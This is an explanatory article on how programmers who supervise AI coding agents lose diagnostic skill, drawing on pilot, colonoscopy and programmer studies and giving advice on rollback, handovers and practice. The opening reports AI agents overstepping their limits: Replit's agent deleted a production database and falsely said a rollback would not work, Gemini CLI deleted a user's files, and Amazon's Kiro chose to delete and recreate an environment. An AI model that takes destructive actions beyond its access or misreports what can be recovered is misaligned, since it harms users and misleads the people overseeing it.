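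When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback (returning to an earlier saved state) would not work. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data manually anyway. NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the tool had backups that a user could restore with one click. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about the backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

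The deletion happened because the agent had access it should not have had. Backups existed, but false information nearly made the loss permanent. Lost skill explains very little of this, since SaaStr describes the project as an attempt to build software without a developer. A practised database engineer would probably have checked the backups before believing the agent, but Lemkin had no such practice to lose. The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked", is weak evidence of the cause.

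Replit later separated the two databases, and its *Data recovery* page now lists a different recovery method for each. On the Core plan, a user can restore the production database to any moment in the past seven days, so if nobody notices a fault within that time, the user can no longer restore the database to its state before the fault.

The engineer Vanlightly discusses this case and another from a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Neither case is good evidence of how a professional team would cope.

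#### Amazon's outages

Accounts conflict about two cases involving professional engineers at Amazon. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that a system used by customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

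Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as a brief interruption to one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. Both accounts of the cause can be true, with the agent choosing to make the deletion and an overly broad permission allowing it.

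Neither account describes how the engineers spent the 13 hours. They may have understood the problem at once and waited for the environment to rebuild, or struggled to repair a system they no longer knew well.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in a week. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says that one lasted six hours and blocked checkout and account access. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the phrase was removed before staff met to discuss them. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* quotes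 the company as saying that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

By Amazon's account, the engineer had bad information and the system had too few limits. An engineer with more recent practice might have recognised the advice as wrong, but Amazon's statement doesn't describe this engineer's experience. The missing phrase suggests that somebody at Amazon suspected a wider problem with AI-assisted changes, but it doesn't show what the problem was. Serious outages can also happen without an AI agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed an earlier AWS outage on a bug in its automation software.

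None of these cases establishes that anyone had lost a skill. That may be partly because skill is harder to investigate than access, since investigators can find a misconfigured role in the settings but a slow diagnosis leaves little trace. A team can improve its own record by noting when it stopped the damage, when it first had the correct explanation, and what it was waiting for in between. If people had the access, backups and information they needed and the repair still took far longer than it once would have, it is reasonable to suspect a loss of skill.

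#### When the AI service is down

An outage at the AI provider looks like a cleaner test in one respect, because the team has the same people and code but no agent. Public accounts of how programmers worked through one are scarce, so a team may have to keep its own. It should interpret them cautiously, because programmers may do little that day if they expect the service back soon, and those who carry on have also lost the tool they use to search the codebase. A fairer test would compare how long a routine bug fix takes now without the agent to how long it took before the team had one.

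An AI outage is dangerous when the team's own product fails at the same time. Everything the on-call programmer needs to stop the damage should therefore be usable without an agent, including the passwords, the instructions and the command that restores the previous version. The team can check this in an afternoon by switching the agent off and following the instructions on a test system.

### Stop the damage before looking for the cause

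How a team should respond depends on how fast the failure spreads and how much of it the team can undo. If stopping the system would do little harm, software should stop it without waiting for a person. For instance, during a staged release, a tool can return users to the old version if errors rise. To stop a misbehaving agent, the software should end its session, withdraw its access, and cancel any jobs it has queued.

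Automatic rollback can restore the old code, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. If the new version has changed how the program stores its data, the old version may not be able to read it, so the team should rehearse the rollback with data that the new version has written. If an automatic stop closes the checkout once a week for no reason, people will be tempted to disable it. Switching off one feature is often better than switching off the whole service.

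When shutting the system down completely would do too much harm, the programmer on call needs a rehearsed first response that limits the damage and gives them time to find the cause. The airspeed procedure was meant to do this by giving pilots precautionary settings for the plane's pitch and thrust. A shop could accept orders but wait to charge for them, or let customers view their accounts but not change anything. The response has to be safe whatever the cause, because nobody knows the cause yet. The programmer also needs the authority to start the response without first waking a manager.

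The first response to a failure can be rough. On Air France 447, the co-pilot who was not flying called out imprecise corrections to the flight path, and the BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash, considered them sufficient for the short term.

Once the damage has stopped, the programmer can take time over the diagnosis. Before repairing anything, they should save the logs and a copy of the data, because a repair can destroy evidence. They can then list the events in order and test a possible explanation on the copy. For example, if they think the agent's change damages only orders with a discount code, they can look for a damaged order without one. A fresh agent can help search the logs, as long as it can't change the live system.

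Only one person or agent should make changes during this work. Late in the Air France flight, one co-pilot took control without fully announcing it, the other took it back without a word, and at one point both were moving their controls. A programmer who begins a repair while the agent is still running creates the same confusion, because it is unclear which of them made the latest change.

Some failures happen too fast for any of these responses. Suppose an agent has written a program that sends irreversible bank transfers, and a fault could empty the company's account in ten seconds. A person can't react in that time, and an automatic check that runs once a minute would also be too late. If the company can't afford the loss, it should either cap the total that the program can send in an hour, which limits the loss, or hold each transfer for a day before it becomes final, which gives the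 team time to cancel it. If it can do neither, it should not deploy the program.

### What a handover record should contain

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes operators who came in early to get a feel for the process before their shift began. In a control room, the outgoing operator is also there to answer questions. A programmer taking over from a failed agent gets no such overlap, so a written record has to explain as much about the state of the work as it can.

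The handover on Air France 447 shows that more than technical facts matter when one person takes over from another. The captain listened to the briefing between his two co-pilots, then left for his rest without formally saying which of them was in charge or responding to one co-pilot's worries about the weather ahead. The BEA found no missing information that would have changed what followed, but it thought the vagueness had added to that co-pilot's stress. After the autopilot disconnected, leadership passed to his more experienced colleague without anyone saying so.

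The table gives an invented record for the agent that got stuck while moving customer addresses.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Priya decides. Tom makes all changes. The agent stopped at 14:20 and has no access. |
| Goal and limits | Move addresses to the new table. Leave billing alone. |
| Current state | 60% of addresses copied. The shop still saves new ones to the old table. |
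| Actions outside the code | At 13:52 the agent switched off the nightly check for duplicates. |
| What has already failed | Two attempts to copy addresses that have no postcode. |
| What the team can undo | Backup from 13:30, available for seven days. |
| What nobody has checked | Whether parcels sent since 13:52 have the right address. |

The entries for the current state and the agent's actions should come from system logs, not from the agent's summary. The agent can draft the goal and the list of failed attempts, and the programmer should mark anything they have not confirmed. The entries should distinguish "The agent reports that no orders were affected" from "Tom checked 50 orders and found no errors".

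The team has to update the record during the run, since a failing agent may stop before it can write anything. The team should also keep a copy outside the AI service. To test the record, the programmer can give it to a colleague who didn't work on the task and ask what they would do next. If the colleague would restart the agent with its old access, or can't find the backup, the record needs more work.

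### An invented example

Suppose an online shop releases an agent's change to the code that updates customers' orders. A fault in the change corrupts 50 database rows a second, or 3,000 a minute. The programmer on call is skilled but has never read this code, and needs 30 minutes to work out what is happening before switching it off. The following table compares this response with others.

| Response | Time until corruption stops | Corrupted rows |
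|---|---|---|
| An automatic check stops the updates | 1 minute | 3,000 |
| The programmer uses a rehearsed response to pause all updates | 5 minutes | 15,000 |
| A programmer who knows the code finds the cause first | 15 minutes | 45,000 |
| A programmer who doesn't know the code finds the cause first | 30 minutes | 90,000 |
| Nobody notices for two hours, and then the same programmer needs 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 450,000 |

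Knowing the code saves 45,000 rows, the rehearsed pause saves 75,000, and the automatic stop saves 87,000. In this example, the shop should therefore build the stop and rehearse the pause before it relies on anyone to diagnose the problem quickly.

Reverting the code prevents further corruption but doesn't repair the corrupted rows, whether there are 3,000 or 90,000. The shop could restore the whole database to its state just before the release, but that would erase any valid orders placed since then. If customers were placing two valid orders a second, the shop would lose 120 orders by restoring after one minute and 3,600 by restoring after half an hour.

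A better method is to restore the backup as a separate copy and take only the damaged rows from it. This requires a list of the rows the faulty code changed. If the shop logged them, a programmer can write a script to restore them, and 90,000 rows may take little more work than 3,000. Without a log, someone has to decide for each changed row whether the fault or a customer changed it. At a minute a row, 3,000 rows would take 50 hours and 90,000 would take 1,500. Repairing the data also won't bring back parcels the shop has already sent to the wrong address.

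The programmer's skill still matters after an automatic stop, because they must understand the fault to write a repair script that doesn't make the data worse. They can spend two hours understanding it without losing another row. The automatic stop works only if its check can detect a corrupted row. A check that each order's total matches the prices of its items would detect a wrong total within a minute, but not a fault that swapped two customers' addresses, which the shop might discover only when the parcels arrived.

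## Keeping experienced programmers in practice

An automatic stop gives a programmer time to find the cause of a failure, but the programmer still needs the skill to find it. Bainbridge described how unused skills fade, which researchers call skill decay. Programming draws on many skills, so a team with limited time for practice needs to know which ones fade.

### What pilots forget

Research on pilots suggests that the thinking involved in flying fades sooner than the handling of the controls. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps, picturing where the plane was, and recognising abnormal situations.

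*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. Sixteen working airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours on tests in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

The 16 pilots flew part of the time without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two of them practised this even occasionally. Even so, the pilots left their assigned course only once in 48 assignments while approaching the airport area. They strayed from their assigned altitude five times in 48, compared with once on autopilot, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect of automation in this phase. The researchers judged the pilots' manual skills mostly intact but a little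 rusty, as Ebbatson and colleagues had in 2010.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. They used older radio beacons instead, which all had trained with but none still practised using. All but one could still tune in a beacon. Their mistakes came later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what to do next. Four read a new altitude off the chart and said it aloud, but did not descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, and three went below the minimum safe height. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

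The researchers also introduced three instrument failures and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often didn't work out what. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked it against the others, and all five drifted off their altitude. So did seven of the 11 who checked. In the third failure, every airspeed reading was wrong, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four or more times before they resolved the problem.

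Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and inferred the decline from what the pilots remembered of their training, which is an important weakness. These pilots may never have been very good at diagnosing faults, or the navigation exercise may have been harder than the steering. The co-pilot was also told not to volunteer help, which would be unusual on a real flight. The 1971 experiment provides stronger evidence of decline because it first trained people to a known standard, and it found the same contrast.

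These results conflict with Bainbridge's view that operators first lose the fine control of a process, such as how far to move a valve and when. These pilots retained their control skills well, but such skills can still fade with disuse. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing without the usual automatic guidance. The pilots' level of practice and training made a significant difference. Because the pilots differed in both, the result can't be attributed to recent practice alone.

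Casner later offered an explanation, quoted in Inside Science. People learn hand-eye skills by repeating them until they become automatic, like riding a bike, and these skills tend to last. Cognitive skills, by contrast, require a person to stop and think about the situation.

For a programmer, writing routine code in a familiar language is the closest equivalent to steering, and working out where a program has gone wrong is the closest to navigating. The comparison is loose, since even routine code takes more thought than holding an altitude, but it suggests where to expect trouble. A programmer who has not written code by hand for a year may forget a function's name and can look it up in seconds, but can't look up which of 40 components to suspect when the shop's sales figures are wrong.

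#### Does following along help?

Pilots are supposed to check the automation's work as it goes, for example by making their own rough calculation of where to begin the descent. If this kept their skills fresh, programmers might stay in practice just by supervising attentively.

Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time when the flight management computer was available and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

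The researchers think pilots who follow the computer's work keep their skills and those who don't lose them. This is possible, but testing 16 pilots once can't show whether the inattention came before the loss of skill. Someone prone to distraction might fly badly in a test even if they had lost no skill. The researchers themselves wondered whether people can get any better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. A team would be unwise to rely on careful supervision as its only form of practice.

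### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

Colonoscopy provides a direct comparison of experts before and after they began using AI. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors often judge their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

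In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in the 648 examinations they did without AI was 22.4%, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

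A fall of this size would matter to patients, but loss of skill may not explain it. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, so other changes between the periods could have affected the result. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which was about as long. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

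The results with AI also cast doubt on the idea that the doctors had only become worse at working unaided. If that were the whole explanation, their results with AI should have been at least as good as before. But in the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. They may have become less attentive in general, but busier clinics or different patients could have had the same effect. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two rates was small enough to be due to chance.

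Disuse is an unlikely cause, because these doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience and were still doing hundreds of examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect over-reliance instead. A doctor who is used to having the AI point things out may be less motivated and less focused when it is off, and more practice wouldn't necessarily fix that.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since published a larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, with a different result. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres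 across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was taken away as they had before using it. The less experienced ones improved while they had it, but after adjustment for differences such as patients' age, they showed no lasting gain or loss. This is evidence against a large, general deskilling effect, but a small one remains possible. A simple calculation from the experienced doctors' results gives a plausible range from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of nearly three. These results neither confirm the Polish result nor completely rule it out. Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between opposing groups of researchers.

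In both countries, the doctors still moved the camera, examined the bowel and decided what to remove, while the AI only flagged suspicious areas. The Norwegian trial is reassuring about similar tools for programmers, such as an AI reviewer that flags suspicious lines. But a coding agent takes over far more of the work, so its supervisor may lose more practice than these doctors did.

### What programmers report

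Most of the evidence on programmers comes from surveys and interviews. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) comes closest to identifying which parts of the job people have stopped doing. Its 48 participants, most of them software engineers, rated 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

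The respondents reported only small average differences in writing, restructuring and fixing code. The larger differences were in the work around the code. With AI, they less often broke problems into parts, searched documentation, talked to colleagues about technical problems or used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program line by line to see what it does. The changes were greater among people with at least five years' experience.

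If these answers are accurate, experienced programmers are getting less practice at some of the thinking they would need to diagnose a failure. This is similar to the pattern in the pilots, whose computers had taken over keeping track. But the survey is small and relies partly on people's memories of how they used to work. It also measured people's habits and didn't test their skills, so someone who hasn't opened a debugger in months may still remember how to use it.

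ITPro's *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* reports that 63% of 1,000 developers surveyed by the software company Adaptavist thought AI had reduced how much they learned through hands-on coding. Among experienced developers, 45% said they had fewer opportunities to learn.

The best-known survey of programmers, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), is harder to interpret. It received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*, 59% of developers intentionally avoid AI at work or school, and 17% gave losing job skills as a reason some avoid it. However, TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* presents what seems to be the same 17% as people concerned that AI may replace them, which is a fear of layoffs rather than skill decay.

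TechRadar also reports that 17.2% of respondents don't use AI tools at all. Most of the 59% therefore probably do some of their work without AI, which would give them some practice. As Our World in Data notes, anyone can take part in the survey and the respondents are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for programmers in general.

Some programmers say that AI has increased what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler et al., 2026) analysed 331 answers from a survey of Microsoft developers in August 2026. About 45% described doing familiar work faster. Another 37% described work they had previously lacked the skill or time to do, and 12% described new work such as setting standards for agents. Some said they had learned new skills. One developer said they could still do everything without AI, only more slowly.

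These gains may be real, but developers reported them when asked whether AI let them do anything they couldn't do before, which didn't prompt them to mention what they could no longer do. Fewer than one in ten of the invited developers replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to. The researchers also warn, partly on the basis of earlier research, that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge, but the researchers did not test how well anyone judged an agent's work.

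The learning company O'Reilly argues that developers are spending the time AI saves them on learning other things. In ITPro's *The challenge now is making sure the next generation develops those same foundations*, it reports that UK use of its generative AI material rose by 89% in a year, while use of its material on programming fundamentals fell by 74%. Experienced programmers rarely take courses in fundamentals, so the fall is weak evidence about their skills. The rise doesn't show that anyone has kept up their debugging either. O'Reilly also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells the courses.

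None of these surveys tested people's programming before and after they began using agents. They give a team good reason to check for skill decay and some idea of where to look, but they don't provide an estimate of how much decay to expect.

### What different kinds of practice train

Rules in other professions show both good and bad ways to keep people in practice. Casner and colleagues mention that a pilot in the United States can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight with no passengers, but the limit for flying by instruments is only six months. The difference makes sense because instrument flying depends more on thinking, which pilots are more likely to forget.

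Rules about inactivity don't help much when people are busy supervising a machine. An airline pilot may fly every week and do very little navigating. A programmer who merges ten changes a day looks active by any ordinary measure, even if an agent wrote all ten. A team that wants a rule like the pilots' should track something more specific, such as how long it has been since each person traced a fault to its cause without an agent.

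Many airlines also let their pilots switch off the automation to practise. Of the 16 pilots in the simulator study, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but only two of them also switched off the flight director. The other nine practised moving the controls while a display showed them how. Casner and colleagues thought this probably wasn't enough to maintain even the skill of reading the instruments. A programmer who asks an agent for the cause of a bug and then types in the repair by hand is practising in much the same way, because the agent has found the cause, and finding it is the skill that fades.

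Simulators let people practise handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Licensed operators of nuclear plants in the United States have to requalify regularly, partly in a simulator. The equivalent for software teams is an outage drill, in which someone deliberately breaks a test system and the people on call have to fix it. A test system is cheap compared with a model of a control room, and it can be an almost exact copy of the production system.

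Drills can still fail to teach what people need. In the simulator study, seven of the pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others in any of the three failures. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Similarly, a software team that rehearses the same database crash every quarter will get good at handling that crash but may not learn to diagnose unfamiliar ones.

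IT Brew asked two people in the industry how programmers can stay in practice. Cassidy Williams of GitHub recommends that they keep writing code by hand. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, recommends an oral defence, in which a developer explains why they accepted what the AI produced. An oral defence takes little effort and would quickly expose someone who hadn't understood a change. But the developer is explaining a solution they already have, whereas during an outage they would need to find one.

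Frederici also says he keeps up his knowledge of software architecture, without regularly writing code, by thinking critically about everything his company develops. That may well work for architecture, since he is still practising it, but it doesn't mean he could find an urgent fault in the payment code.

| Practice | What it trains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a feature without AI | Design, the language, and knowledge of one part of the codebase | Diagnosis, except of the programmer's own mistakes |
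| Fixing a real bug without AI | Diagnosis in the current codebase | Urgency and working with others |
| An outage drill | Diagnosis under pressure, access to the right tools, and agreeing who decides | Failures that nobody thought to include |
| Defending a change aloud | Understanding and explaining a design | Searching for an unknown cause |
| Working out an answer before reading the agent's | Attention to the agent's work, and some diagnosis | Making the repair |

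These judgements are based on what each activity requires people to do. The sources on this question cite no trial that compares the five activities for programmers who supervise agents.

### Practising diagnosis

For most teams, diagnosis deserves more practice time than writing code. Diagnostic skill seems to fade sooner, if programmers are anything like pilots. Programmers also need it when an agent gives up, since an agent that knew the cause could usually write the fix. Compilers and tests catch many coding mistakes within seconds, but a programmer looking for the cause of a problem in the wrong place gets much less help.

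Suppose an online shop's daily report shows no sales in Portugal. A programmer would first check whether the sales are missing or only the report is wrong. If the orders exist, they could follow one through the system and compare it with an order from Spain, which does appear in the report. They might find that the Portuguese order disappears when the program groups sales by day. Portugal's clocks are an hour behind Spain's, so they might suspect the time zone. If that is right, sales from other countries in the same time zone, such as Britain, should be missing too. The programmer would have to look for another cause if the report includes British sales.

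The repair might take one line. Nearly all the skill is in choosing what to compare and in giving up a theory when the evidence goes against it. Someone who reads only the agent's final explanation practices neither, because it leaves out the theories that failed.

A team can build a debugging exercise from one of its own past incidents. A colleague puts the old fault into a copy of the system and gives the programmer only the first complaint the team received. The programmer works without AI but can use documentation, logs and ordinary search. Making the symptom disappear isn't enough to finish the exercise; the programmer must also explain why it happened and name something else that must be true if the explanation is right. Afterwards, the programmer and the colleague compare the programmer's route with what the team did at the time.

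The exercises should vary, because practicing familiar failures seems to have done little to help the pilots. One might involve bad data, another a service that responds too slowly, and another two changes that cause a problem only in combination. Some should have no fault in the code, because an expired password or a full disk can look a lot like a bug.

Programmers will usually have an agent available at work, so the team should also practise with one that is wrong. The colleague saves a mistaken diagnosis from a real session and gives it to the programmer at the start of the exercise. The programmer has to decide whether to believe it, like the pilots with the faulty altimeter. A good habit to practise is finding one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the agent before acting on its report.

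Programmers don't all need the same amount of practice. Those who spend two days a week tracking down faults by hand are already in practice. The exercises matter most for those who are on call for an important service and whose agents rarely fail.

### What regular practice costs

A half-day of practice every fortnight takes 4 of a programmer's 80 working hours, or 5%. For a team of five, that is 520 hours a year, which would cost $52,000 at $100 an hour.

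Suppose the team alternates, fixing a real bug by hand one fortnight and doing an exercise the next. The team had to fix the bug anyway, so only the extra time is lost. If the bug takes four hours by hand and would have taken one hour with an agent, that is three hours. The exercise produces nothing the company can sell, so all four hours spent on it are lost, and someone also has to prepare it. If preparation takes four hours and all five programmers use the same exercise, that adds 48 minutes each. Over the four weeks, each person loses 7.8 of 160 hours, so 5% is still a fair estimate.

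In the earlier example of a team whose agents improved until only 1% of tasks needed rescue, five programmers saved 114 hours a month. Practice would use 43 of those hours, leaving 71. Each programmer would work through 13 exercises a year, whereas without practice they would meet a new kind of failure only about once every two years. An exercise is never quite as demanding as a real failure, though.

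Nobody has established that a fortnight is the right interval for programmers. The pilots in the 1971 experiment had lost a good deal of skill after four months, but they had stopped flying completely, while programmers who supervise agents still read code and think about it, so the right interval could be much longer. People are less likely to let the practice lapse if the interval is short. A team could start with a fortnight and move to once a month if its test results hold up, which would cut the share of time spent on practice to a little over 2%.

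It is better for managers to schedule the half-day and plan for 5% less output from the start than to leave practice to people's spare time or cancel it whenever a deadline approaches. The pilots' experience with the flight director suggests that people may skip practice if it is merely allowed.

### Testing people without the agent

Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task without AI. A team should test it at least once before relying heavily on agents, so that it has a baseline for later results. Casner and colleagues had no such baseline and had to rely on pilots' memories. A team that already uses agents can still start testing now and find out whether unassisted performance is getting worse.

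Defect counts and similar figures are a poor substitute for testing a programmer's skills. Frederici suggests watching for a rise in defects, security incidents or trouble handling more users as signs that a developer is losing ability, but when an agent writes the code, those figures also depend on the agent. Williams suggests a better warning sign, which is that a person can't answer questions about the code they produce, though they may only have hurried through one review.

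The exercises described above can serve as the test. The team could collect 12 past faults and sort them into two sets of six that look about equally difficult. Half the programmers would get set A now and set B in six months, and the other half would get them in the opposite order. If set B turns out to be harder, half the programmers will have it in the first test and half in the second, so the difference won't look like a decline. The Polish study had no similar safeguard when its mix of patients changed.

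For each fault, the tester records whether the programmer found the true cause, how long it took, and how many wrong repairs they tried. The wrong repairs matter because someone who guesses quickly may look faster than someone who thinks. Nobody should practise on the test faults beforehand, because the results would then reflect memory of those faults rather than skill at diagnosis.

A small team will get an uncertain answer. Suppose eight programmers take an average of 40 minutes per fault in the first test and 50 minutes in the second. If the changes in their individual averages have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about 3 minutes faster to 23 minutes slower. The team has some reason for concern but can't be sure that anything has declined. Since practice takes little time, the team might reasonably do more of it anyway and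 test again. As with planted defects, the manager should see only the team's average.

If people have become slower, the next step is to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. They may have lost some general skill at diagnosis, or they may no longer know their own codebase. To find out which, the tester can add a few faults to a program that nobody on the team has seen. Programmers who are slow there too need more practice at diagnosis. Those who are slow only in their own code would benefit more from writing and repairing parts of it by hand.

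They may also just be rusty. Someone who struggles with the first fault but is back to their old speed by the fourth probably needs an occasional refresher more than a training course. If people do well in the test but badly in their ordinary work without the agent, they may have the skill but not be making the effort, which is roughly what Budzyń and colleagues suspected of the Polish doctors. More exercises would then be a waste of time, and the team should look at how much time and attention people have for the work.

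## Training programmers who have always had agents

Practising without an agent helps programmers keep skills they already have, but someone who has used AI since their first programming course may never have learned to trace a fault through unfamiliar code. Researchers call learning a skill for the first time "skill formation". Bainbridge's operators formed their skills by running plants by hand, while many future supervisors of coding agents won't have done the equivalent work.

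Trainee surgeons have already faced a similar problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which an expert surgeon controls the whole procedure from a console. Because the surgeon needed less help from trainees, the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn. Junior programmers have often learned by fixing small bugs that senior programmers didn't have time to fix. If an agent fixes those bugs, the team may not notice that its junior programmers have lost a way to learn.

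### What programmers learned while using AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the closest experiment on working programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. The others had the same instructions and web search, but no AI.

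Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points on concepts, reading code and finding errors. The researchers left out code-writing questions because people can easily look up syntax.

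According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper's text gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. AI did help people finish, since all 26 people who had it completed both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

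The gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors while working, a median of three compared with one. Some of these errors, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for its result, forced them to learn how Trio worked. Shen and Tamkin think that solving such errors on their own taught people to debug. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

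The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
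| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Participants chose their own patterns, so these results are not evidence that trainees only need to copy the better habits. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The highest score, 86%, comes from only two people.

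People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so a team shouldn't count retyping as practice.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but the paper's table shows that 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when experienced programmers learn an unfamiliar library. Complete beginners might lose more, because they have less knowledge to connect new code to, or they might gain more, because they can ask the AI for as many explanations as they need.

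The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted. The experiment also did not test coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because the person has even less to do. That seems likely for someone who hands over the whole task, but a trainee could also write the code themselves and use an agent only for explanations.

### What students remembered of their own code

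An experiment with less experienced people did include a delayed test. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and their colleagues gave computer science students three short C programming tasks. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off. The students answered ten questions about the tasks immediately afterwards, and the same questions again 48 hours later.

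| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall score immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
| Could not recall any line after 48 hours | 41% | 4% |

Both groups forgot at about the same rate. The students with ChatGPT remembered less two days later because they had learned less at the start. They also credited themselves with 45% of the code they submitted, compared with 81% in the other group.

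Remembering how a program works helps someone who has to repair it at night, but recall alone doesn't show that they can repair it, and the researchers did not ask students to write or debug a new program without help. The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24, so some of the difference in recall may come from shorter exposure to the code. That possibility may not matter much to an employer, since trainees who finish early usually move on to the next task, but it matters a lot to a trainer, who could have them use the saved time to study the code.

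### Why finished work is a poor measure of learning

The quality of a finished program depends on both the person and the tool, so as the tool improves, the program becomes weaker evidence of the person's ability. The ChatGPT group's programs scored an average of 20 percentage points higher, and a manager who saw only the programs would have concluded that this group had learned more.

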